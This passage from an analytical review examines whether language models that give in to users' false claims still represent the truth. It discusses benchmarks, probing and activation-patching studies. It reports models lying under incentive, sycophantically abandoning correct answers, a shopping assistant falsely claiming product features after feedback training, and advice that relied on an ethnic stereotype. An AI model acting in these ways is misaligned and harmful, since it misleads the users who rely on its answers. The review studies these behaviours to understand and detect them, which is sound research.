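If ablation weakened the avoidance, the model could still be lying to the user, because liars also use the truth to guide what they do. Self-deception would be the better explanation only if the model also accepted the false answer. Even then, Bach and Johnston could explain all these findings without positing an intention. The intentionalist's best support here would be the flexibility that Funkhouser and Barrett emphasise. To test for this, researchers could present the evidence for Canberra in forms absent from earlier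 tests, such as a map or a passing mention of where parliament sits, and see whether the model finds new ways to avoid it that depend on the same truth signal.

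## Models that give the right answer when asked another way

Looking for a truth signal requires access to a model's internal activity, but a simpler test uses only its answers. If a model agrees with a user who says Sydney is the capital of Australia, but answers "Canberra" in a neutral run, without the user's remark, ignorance is a poor explanation for its agreement. Several papers use some version of this test as the basis for claiming that a model knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

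### Ruling out ignorance

The test is harder to run when the question itself contains the falsehood, because there is no separate remark to delete. One example is "Why does swimming right after eating give you dangerous stomach cramps?" A model that explains the cramps may be going along with the user, or it may have learned the myth in training and have no correct answer to give.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), which introduced a benchmark called SYCON-Bench, took questions where models had failed to point out a false assumption and asked the models directly whether the assumption was true. Depending on the model, 51% to 75% of the answers correctly called it false. The paper treats this as evidence of sycophancy, but in the remaining quarter to nearly half of cases the model may simply have been mistaken, and random guessing would be right 50%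 of the time.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, got a much clearer result. They mainly wanted to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and they needed thousands of examples of sycophancy to do so. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write questions with false assumptions, each with a correction and four scripted pushbacks, and kept 6,914 after filtering. They then tested two Qwen models on these questions. In one conversation, the model first explains that any bright enough light can produce a rainbow. When the user replies that they always learned rainbows only come from the sun, the model tells them they are right.

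Outside these conversations, Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed each model the correction and the false assumption in random order and asked which was true. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Conversations | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Model never gave in | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Model gave in at some point | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Model gave in on the first turn | 95.6% | 97.1% |

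They conclude that giving in was genuine sycophancy. This seems mostly right, but the percentages slightly overstate how often the models knew the answer, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right option half the time. If a share k of the answers come from knowledge and the rest are guesses, the score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 95.6% then implies that the first model knew the answer in about 91% of the cases where it gave in immediately, and 97.1% implies about 94% for the second. Ignorance could still explain a few of the first-turn failures.

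Choosing between two statements is also easier than noticing, unprompted, that a question assumes something false. A model might recognise the correction about cramps when shown it, but never have worked it out while answering the swimming question. This worry applies mainly to the first turn. A model that gives in later has usually already stated the correction in the same conversation, which is better evidence of knowledge than any separate quiz.

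### Comparing belief with statement

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the same comparison into a test of honesty. They say a model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends someone to accept that statement as true. They define its belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. For each of 1,500 examples, they asked the model a factual question three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions when the answer was one of two options. If the answers conflicted, they recorded no belief.

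Ren and colleagues also gave the model a separate prompt that gave it a reason to make a false statement. These prompts fall into six types. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one type in which the model privately receives certain facts and encouragement to tell the user a false story. Ren and colleagues counted a reply as a lie only if it took a clear position that contradicted the model's belief, so evasive replies did not count.

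Among the models with listed rates, the share of examples containing a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are a poor guide to how often current models lie. The relationship with scale may be a better guide. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). If knowing more doesn't make models more honest, their lies can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

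Ren and colleagues left prompts that cite new evidence out of MASK, since these might change the model's belief instead of tempting it to contradict one. Sycophancy experiments can't separate these two effects as cleanly, because a user who says "I think it's Sydney" when asking for Australia's capital is both putting pressure on the model and giving it weak evidence. A sycophantic answer might therefore come from a change of mind, while the lies in MASK are closer to deceiving other people.

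Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs at all. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced with indifference to the truth. Their index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question and whether it then claims that the statement is true. A sincere model has r near 1. One that systematically says the opposite of what it believes has r near −1. In both cases BI is near 0, because the claims depend on the beliefs. If they are unrelated, BI is near 1.

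In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the model was a shopping assistant whose customer wanted a particular feature at the lowest price. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or did not establish either. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after training it on human feedback for customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the model told the customer that the product had the feature.

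| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. The model's beliefs, as measured by multiple choice, did not worsen by a similar amount, so Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the model less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

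However, a speaker can get a high index without being indifferent to the truth. Suppose a salesman knows exactly which products lack the feature but tells nearly every customer that theirs has it. His claims would hardly correlate with his beliefs, because he almost always makes the same claim. He would score as a bullshitter, although half of what he says might be knowing lies. The index shows that the truth has little effect on the claim, but the speaker may still know the truth.

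### What a later answer can establish

All these comparisons are between answers given in different contexts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in treating the second answer as evidence about the first. The researchers gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom. If Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carl, then Ann can contact Carl. Harder puzzles involve more people, and sometimes a link is missing.

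The researchers asked each model a hard question, then a simpler one in the same conversation that depended on the same crucial fact. They treated the answer to the simpler question as what the model believed and the answer to the hard one as what it chose to express, citing the psychological principle that people are more likely to reveal their beliefs when a question takes little effort. Their score for deceptive behaviour is based on how often a model gets the hard question wrong and the simpler one right. This score rose with question difficulty for most models.

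Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score cannot distinguish deception from a lack of ability, since it would also rise if a model simply found the hard questions difficult. They therefore combine it with a second score for errors that lean in one direction, such as reporting nonexistent connections more often than missing real ones. They regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

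Shkolnikov (2026) disagrees in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, arguing that lopsided errors could come from how a model represents the puzzle, and that nothing in the experiment shows the model would benefit from misleading the user. Shkolnikov's more general objection is that the later answer doesn't establish what the model believed earlier. The simple question changes the model's internal state before it replies, so the reply shows what the model favours after reading that question. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as proof that the belief or choice it describes existed earlier.

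Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told each model to choose one secretly and had it reply only "DONE". When later asked what it had chosen, the model named an option, but its answers varied across all ten from run to run. No choice can have existed beforehand. The text before the later question was identical in every run, so the model's state was identical too and could not have contained option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability, which shows that these models could report a secret choice when one existed.

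The objection applies only partly to Canberra. The secret choice was nowhere in the model before the question came, but whatever enables a model to answer "Canberra" in the neutral run is stored in its weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. The weights are the same in the pressured run, so a knowledge check shows that the model had the means to answer correctly when it agreed with the user, but not that it used them. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital can blurt out "Sydney" without thinking of Canberra, and asking her an hour later would not reveal whether she had thought of it.

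A false answer may be weaker evidence than it seems, because chatbots usually choose each word with some randomness and sometimes produce an answer they scored below the correct one. Shkolnikov tested this with questions about records given to the models. In the minority of cases where the sampling rules left the false answer possible, about one response in five was false, often even though the model had scored the true answer higher. Researchers can avoid this problem by always taking the highest-scoring word or by reading the scores directly.

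A successful knowledge check confirms that an answer was sycophantic and not just mistaken, but it doesn't help settle the dispute about self-deception. In the pressured run, the truth may not have been retrieved, or it may have been replaced, outweighed or used to guide avoidance. In all four cases, the model would still pick the correct statement in a neutral run. The scores above 95% are about equally likely in each case, so they leave the odds between intentionalism and deflationism at 1 to 1.

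Researchers can learn slightly more from behaviour by varying what the model knows. If the shopping assistant had been using the truth to steer away from it, learning that a product lacked a feature should have made it more likely to claim the feature than having no information did. Liang and colleagues found the reverse. The model claimed the feature in 67.9% of cases where the information was negative and in 84.5% of cases where it was missing. Knowing the truth seems to have restrained the model a little, which fits the truth being outweighed better than it fits the model using the truth to avoid it, at least on average and for one small model.

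*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) allows a similar comparison using content-free pushback. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user then said only that the answer seemed wrong, 71 of the 119 right answers became wrong and 12 of the 81 wrong answers became right. This can happen even if the model isn't avoiding the truth. A trivia question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that merely abandons its first answer and tries another will usually do worse if it started out right. Tran thinks the pattern resembles added randomness, and no truth signal is needed to explain it.

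### Whether the model goes on to treat the false answer as true

Behaviour may be more useful for judging whether a model has accepted the false answer, since a model that has accepted it should reason from it and should not drop it as soon as the pressure ends. To test this, researchers have to remove the pressure within the same conversation. A new conversation contains neither the user's remark nor the model's false answer, so even a model that had completely accepted the answer could show no sign of it there.

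Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. After it had responded to the tempting prompts, they added a message meant to take it out of its role and asked whether its previous statement was honest. Excluding evasive replies, the model's verdicts matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. That figure covers honest statements as well as lies, so it is not the share of lies the model admitted, but it does show that the model didn't call every statement dishonest. The result appears to be good evidence that GPT-4o had not accepted many of its false statements, but Shkolnikov's objection applies here too, because the model might have noticed that a statement was false only when it reread it. One way to check would be to present the same statements to the model as somebody else's. If it spotted the falsehoods equally well, its "confessions" would be no special evidence about its earlier state.

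Tran's experiment gives a measure closer to the moment of agreement. Tran rated how true the model considered each answer, using the probability it assigned to "true" over "false". When the user challenged an answer and suggested a wrong one, the model switched from right to wrong on 30 questions, and its rating fell by an average of 0.845. Since ratings cannot exceed 1, the wrong answers it adopted averaged at most 0.155. Switching alone doesn't explain the fall, because the rating rose by 0.148 when the model switched from a wrong answer to a correct one the user suggested.

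The model appears to repeat the user's answer without accepting it. The evidence for this is weaker if the model rated the answer without the user's challenge in its context, because the rating would then be just another test of its knowledge. This is also a small exploratory result from one model. Tran found that other measures of confidence moved differently in the same conversations, so none of them can safely be treated as a measure of what the model believes.

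*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SycEval, as finding that once a model yields to a user, it often continues to agree over later turns. This could happen because the model has accepted the claim, because it tends to stay consistent with the conversation, which still contains the user's remark and its own agreement, or because it is lying. In one of the six MASK prompt types, a model is asked to confirm a falsehood it has just told, and models lied not much less often in that type than in the others.

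Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, studied much longer arguments with newer models. A second language model played a user who was confidently wrong and kept finding new arguments for up to 25 turns. A judge model scored each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for asserting the falsehood outright, which Tang and colleagues call collapse. On 100 questions with false assumptions, the collapse rates were:

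| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The rates include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model did not state the correct position even at the start. Before collapsing, models sometimes made a partial concession and then returned to the correct position, and the more resistant models did this more often. Such a concession is evidently not acceptance. Collapse is harder to interpret because Tang and colleagues end the conversation there. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do the same with their false assumptions, because the next scripted pushback would make no sense once the model had agreed. Neither set of conversations can show whether a model returns to the facts after giving in. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran debates in which they assign the model a position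 to defend on a contested question, and these continue after the model gives in. It may abandon the position on one turn, partly recover it on the next and then abandon it again. This is a kind of reversion, but the debates involve no checkable falsehood, so they provide little evidence about whether a model accepts one.

Some models in SPINE also write out their reasoning before they reply. When these models collapsed on the false assumptions, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. The objection about later answers is much weaker here, because the model wrote the reasoning in the same run as the false reply and before it.

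A model can also use a claim without asserting it. In a second set of conversations, the simulated user relied on a stereotype. In one case, the user was a traveller who assumed that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The model told the traveller that they did not have to believe everyone was out to get them but should act as if that were true. The judge did not record a collapse because the model never asserted the stereotype, but the advice depended on it. Whether a model asserts a claim is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is using that claim.

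A better test would ask the follow-up questions in the same conversation, after the model has given in on a question of fact. Ren and colleagues already use related questions to check that a belief is stable, but only in neutral runs. To lift the pressure before these questions, the user would say that they had only been guessing and would like the model's own view, without naming an answer. If the user instead said "Sorry, I was wrong, it's Canberra", a sycophantic model would agree with that new opinion too.

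## Probing: whether the truth can still be read off when the model agrees with a falsehood

Asking a model the same question again shows that it can answer correctly, but not what it represented while it was agreeing with the user. Researchers can run a probe while the model is agreeing. If the probe found "Canberra" while the model was writing "Sydney", this would be evidence against truth not retrieved, the pattern in which the model never works out the correct answer. However, this holds only if the probe reads what the model treats as true, and many probes in the sycophancy literature seem to read something else.

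### When a probe's reading counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation inside a model to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy: the reading should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is not enough by itself, because on any usable test set other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe whose training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80%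 to between 40% and 60%, as would happen if the probe had only learned which words go together.

A coherent probe gives a statement and its negation opposite readings, gives paraphrases the same reading, and also works on compound statements. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent.

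Uniformity means that the same method works across subjects, so a probe trained on capital cities also works on arithmetic. The requirement is partly practical, because researchers want to train a probe where they know what the model believes and apply it where they don't, as with sycophancy. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

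The last requirement is use, meaning that the model draws on the representation when it decides what to write. Suppose a model recommends the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If a researcher pushes its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and the model then recommends the more expensive one, it was probably using that representation. Use is the hardest requirement to test, because true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest speaker, even though the two produce different outputs. A truth signal would meet the requirement whether it pulled the model towards "Canberra" or helped it avoid that answer.

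Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation, which can make probe results on sycophancy ambiguous. If a probe marked "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true after a user said so, the probe might have failed, or it might have correctly detected that the model had changed its belief.

### Telling falsehood apart from agreement

A probe can separate sycophantic answers from honest ones almost perfectly without detecting truth. The table shows why with three conversations about Australia's capital.

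| User says | Model answers | Is the answer false? | Does the model agree with the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |
| Canberra | Canberra | No | Yes |

If researchers train a probe only on conversations where the user is wrong, falsehood and agreement always occur together, so the probe can learn to detect either one. It could also learn to detect activity that indicates which answer the model is about to give. Adding conversations where the user is right separates falsehood from agreement, because the model then agrees without saying anything false.

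*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reads an answer signal from activity at the ends of sentences in models' written reasoning. It uses this activity to predict the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of the user's wrong one. The prediction works best for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it explains 74% of the variation in the ratio. The ratio shows how far the model leans towards the user's answer at each sentence. The paper suggests that the underlying states probably involve active suppression of the correct answer, but a model that had never retrieved that answer would lean the same way.

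*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) comes closer to isolating truth. The user asserts either a true or a false value, and the researchers supply the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", in both cases. The pressure and the reply are identical within each pair, so only the truth of the claim differs. The researchers keep only facts that the model judges correctly, and one format uses negated claims to guard against the failure that Herrmann and Levinstein found. But the model did not choose to agree. When it processes a scripted "Yes" to a false claim, its activity may still show that it was about to say no, whereas a model that gives in by itself was about to say yes.

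### Probes for ordinary truths mostly miss sycophantic answers

The most thorough test of whether the same probe can detect truth in both ordinary claims and sycophantic answers is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected true and false claims of five kinds: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They then tested whether a probe trained on one kind worked on the others and on sycophantic answers.

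To build the sycophancy set, they first asked a model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine without any added context, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked the same questions with a made-up biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who states an answer. They counted an example as sycophantic if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. They paired each sycophantic example with a control that had the same question and biography, but with the expert stating the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both halves of the pair, as in the first and third rows of the table above, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

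Ying and colleagues' main model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a sycophancy rate of only 8.5%. It gave in less often when its original answer was correct, and less often the more confident it had been, whether or not it was correct. Some of the switching may therefore be fairly reasonable deference to an apparent expert by a model that was unsure, which would leave less knowledge of the truth for a probe to detect. To address this, they ran one version of the analysis on only the examples where the model had been confident, and another on only those where it had originally been right. The results were similar. Only the second version consists entirely of sycophantic answers in the strict sense, because in the first the original answer could be wrong.

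Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example of one class above a randomly chosen example of the other. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes tested on the kind of data they had been trained on scored above 0.95 for every kind, including sycophancy. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also scored well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers.

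Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this setting they labelled true statements as lies, because a true statement breaks the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary claims, well below chance. Because the labels were reversed, inverting the probe's output would give about 0.72. The literal truth of a statement therefore seems to remain partly readable while the model plays a liar, and in much the same form as usual.

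When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it did well on everything, including sycophancy. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. This is possible, but the combined probe was trained on sycophantic examples, and it could succeed without there being a single signal. Suppose only two numbers in the model's activity matter. For plain claims, the first number is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is 0. For answers to the expert, the first is 0, and the second is +1 if the answer is honest and −1 if it is sycophantic. A probe trained on plain claims uses only the first number, so it does no better than chance on sycophancy. A probe trained on everything adds the two numbers and is always right, even though the two signals are unrelated. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general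 direction may be a mixture of narrower ones.

They also tested whether the directions satisfy the use requirement in a smaller Llama model. They shifted the model's activity along each direction while it answered factual questions, and measured the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of data increased the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced the gap by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced it further. On this evidence, the general direction looks useful for monitoring but is a poor candidate for a belief. However, the questions involved no pressure from a user, so the test doesn't show what any of these directions do when a model gives in to it.

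Assistant training seems to have widened the separation. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The same difference appeared in two Qwen models, but only under one setting of the probe's training. This fits the idea that assistant training changes how models handle agreement, although the shift in geometry could have several causes besides a reward for pleasing users.

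The score above 0.95 within the sycophancy set may be more informative about the four patterns than the failure to transfer. The question, the biography and the agreement are the same in both halves of a pair, yet the model's activity differs depending on whether it would have given the answer anyway. This would be surprising if the expert's remark had stopped the model from evaluating the options at all, so it counts somewhat against the pattern in which the truth is not retrieved. But the probe may be detecting only what wrong options typically look like, or that the answer seems doubtful, which would be close to the suspicion that Mele's deflationary account allows.

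### What separates giving in from holding firm

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on whether a model gives in to pushback. They tested two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on questions built around common misconceptions. After the model answered, the user objected without giving a reason, saying, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its initially correct answers, and Llama abandoned 51.7%.

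A probe on Gemma's residual stream separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. This compares the first two rows of the table, where the replies that give in to the user are also the false ones. A probe with access to the reply could also do well by detecting apologetic wording. In the paper's example, the sycophantic reply opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and the other with "I understand your doubt".

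Only a small group of attention heads, all in the middle layers, carried the signal strongly. These heads attended mostly to the user's doubt and to the model's own conciliatory phrases, while heads with little of the signal spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Pushing the high-signal heads away from sycophancy reduced the rate of abandoned answers to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. A random push to attention heads raised the rate to 45.1% in Gemma but lowered it to 42.7% in Llama, so about a third of the improvement in Llama might not depend on the direction of the push. Even so, the high-signal heads appear to play some causal part in the model's giving in.

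Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work on factual accuracy. About 32% of the top 32 heads were the same for both. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, on a scale where 1 means that two directions point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposites. Because one direction points towards giving in and the other towards truth, a single shared signal would produce a value near −1. The result therefore suggests that the sycophancy and truthful directions are weakly related, with the expected sign.

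Cosines can be misleading because most of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activity hardly vary, and these add noise to the comparison. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. A cosine that gave more weight to the dimensions that vary more explained 98%. The small cosine in Gemma is therefore only modest evidence that the two signals differ.

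The steering results are better evidence. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made its first and second answers more accurate but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. Strengthening a truth signal should make the model hold firm more often if the truth is outweighed, and less often if the truth guides avoidance, so this result fits neither pattern well. It would make sense if the heads respond to the user's doubt whether or not the first answer was true. The truthful direction might also be an incomplete measure of what the model treats as true, and the result comes from one small model.

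### A truth score that comes from the neutral run

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) appears to contradict all this by finding an internal truth score that stays high while the model's explanation departs from it. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda studied three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first used a sparse autoencoder to convert the models' internal activity into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They then asked each model whether a proposed answer to a question was factually correct, yes or no, and trained a probe on the activity just before its reply to distinguish true proposals from false ones.

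They used the probe twice on each question. The score T comes from the neutral run, in which the model considers the correct answer with no user opinion. The score F comes from the pressured run, in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the model writes a short explanation and a verdict. F averages the probe's reading over everything the model writes there. After putting both on a common scale, Shiromani and colleagues define the hypocrisy gap as

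H = T − F

and treat a large gap as a sign that the model knows better than it says.

The internal score that stays high is T, so it was never measured while the model was agreeing with the user. T shows no more than a knowledge check does, and it is a lenient check because the probe only has to accept the correct answer, not also reject the wrong one.

The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting when the model sided with the user. A low F should indicate sycophancy, so the F column shows 1 minus the figure in the paper. The baseline uses the probabilities the model gives to the two verdicts before it writes its explanation.

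| Model | Gap (H) | Neutral score alone (T) | Low pressured score alone (F) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

When Shiromani and colleagues limited the test to questions where the probe indicated that the model knew the answer, H scored 0.74, 0.55 and 0.56 in the three models. They emphasise that H beats the baseline, and they describe F as a poor and sometimes misleading predictor because its AUROC is below 0.5. But a score that is reliably wrong is informative once it is reversed. In two of the three models, reversed F alone does better than H, so subtracting F from the neutral score makes detection worse.

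F is also the only one of the two scores that bears on the truth-tracking requirement. In a sycophantic run, the model explains why a false answer is right, and a low F there can be read in two ways. If the probe detects truth, the model's internal activity marks the explanation as false while the model is writing it. But the probe was trained on prompts that paired questions with right and wrong answers. If it learned only which answers usually go with which questions, an explanation full of the wrong answer would lower F just as much. The effect is clear in Gemma, smaller in Llama and close to zero in Qwen.

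The paper's highest scores, 0.96 for Gemma 7B and 0.94 for Mistral 7B, come from autoencoders that the researchers fine-tuned on sycophancy data, with an objective that acts directly on the relation between neutral and pressured activity. This may make a good specialised detector, but the scores are weaker evidence of what the models represented beforehand. Autoencoders trained from scratch on the task scored only about 0.53 and did worse than the baseline in two of three models. Shiromani and colleagues also caution that by "internal belief" they mean alignment with a learned direction, not belief in a philosophical sense.

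### Whether to expect a single answer

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions, which this section has so far treated as one behaviour. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the assistant declines to take the user's side and the user pushes back in the same way. The researchers trained probes to detect whether the model then gave in, and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation.

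| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The opinions had no checkable truth, so a probe trained on them can't have learned to detect falsehood. In Gemma, it still detected when the model gave in on facts, with a score of 0.87. A sycophancy probe in that model therefore probably detects mostly the giving in itself, whatever the subject. In Llama, more of what the probe detects could be specific to facts, which might be a truth signal or a difference in how people write about facts and opinions. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the wording of the pushback, but say that subtle differences of this kind likely remain.

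Steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, the directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each could control the other's behaviour. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and each direction worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy than on the other. A result about how one model represents the truth may therefore not hold in the other.

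Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and tested each in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the persona 57.8% of the time, while a probe on the model's internal activity identified it every time from layer 14 onwards. Taken at face value, this would mean that the same agreeable reply can have different internal causes, and that looking for a single motive would be a mistake.

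The probe could have reached its perfect score by detecting traces of the instructions that came with each persona. Jain and colleagues therefore tried situations that suggested a motive without any persona, and a probe trained on these still reached 96.7%. But these situations also differ in their wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may be detecting regularities in the text instead of motivational states. All three modes also shared a dominant direction and differed only in weaker ones.

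In their interventions, adding the directions for the approval-seeking mode to a neutral run recovered 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour. In every mode, removing the directions from runs in which the model was already being sycophantic had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The model seems to hold the information in several places. A truth signal could be redundant in the same way, so ablating one direction might have little effect even if the model relied on the truth and therefore met the use requirement.

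Sycophantic answers therefore seem unlikely to all follow the same pattern. Models differ, and a single model may fail to retrieve the truth when it is unsure but retrieve and override it when it is confident. An average score can hide this variation. Suppose a truth signal marked one sycophantic answer in ten so clearly that a probe always ranked it below the honest answers, and the probe couldn't distinguish the other nine from honest answers. The AUROC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is about what Ying and colleagues found. A faint signal in every answer could produce the same score, and so could a slight bias in the probe with no signal at all.

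### Why a failed probe does not prove that the truth is absent

A deflationist cannot conclude from the score of 0.55 that the truth is gone when a model agrees with a user, because the score could have other causes. The model may represent the truth along a different direction under pressure, as in the example with two numbers. It may represent it in a form that no linear probe can read, a possibility Ying and colleagues note they did not investigate. The signal may also be strongest somewhere other than where they measured it. They averaged the activity of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 over the words of the answer, and chose that layer because probes for ordinary truths worked best there. Across most of their models, transfer between ordinary truths and sycophancy peaked in both the middle and late layers.

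The format also differed, since the probes for ordinary truths learned mainly from full statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", while the sycophantic answers had the form "I believe the best answer is (D)". To mark such an answer as false, the probe would need model activity that links the letter to the content of the option. Running the same probe on right and wrong lettered answers from neutral runs would test whether format is the problem. If the probe failed there as well, its failure on sycophantic answers would have little to do with sycophancy. Format is probably not the whole explanation, because it doesn't obviously account for the better transfer in base models.

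A negative result from a probe this unreliable is weak evidence for the deflationary account. A better probe should handle negations and paraphrases, and work on neutral answers in the same format as the pressured ones. It should also work in pressured runs where the model holds firm and in those where the user is right, to show that neither the presence of an opinion nor agreement with it disrupts the probe. If such a probe then failed only when the model itself agreed with a falsehood, the model's representation of the truth would probably be missing or greatly changed. If the probe succeeded in those cases, the truth would still be represented, and the remaining question would be how the model uses it.

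## Activation patching: how a user's opinion displaces the correct answer

Activation patching can show where in a model a user's opinion takes effect. For self-deception, it matters whether the model has already worked out the correct answer by that point, such as "Canberra" for Australia's capital. If it has, the opinion might replace or outweigh that answer, or the model might use the answer to determine what to avoid saying. If not, the model may never retrieve the correct answer.

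### The layer where the wrong answer takes the lead

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models from different families, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. In the pressured run, the user endorsed a randomly chosen wrong option, for example by saying "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user on 63.7% of questions on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

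Some of this agreement is not strictly sycophantic, because the rates include questions the model would have got wrong anyway. But a model that ignored the user and guessed would pick the named option only 25% of the time, so the opinion clearly had a large effect.

Wang and colleagues then traced how the preference forms inside Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they used the logit lens to get a score l for each of the four options, and rescaled the scores so that the leading option got 1 and the last got 0. For option x:

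DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

In the first ten layers, the model did not strongly favour either the correct answer or the user's, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The runs diverged between layers 16 and 19. In the neutral run, the model came to prefer the correct answer. In the pressured run, it moved towards the user's answer, which became dominant at about layer 19. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar shift at about layer 22.

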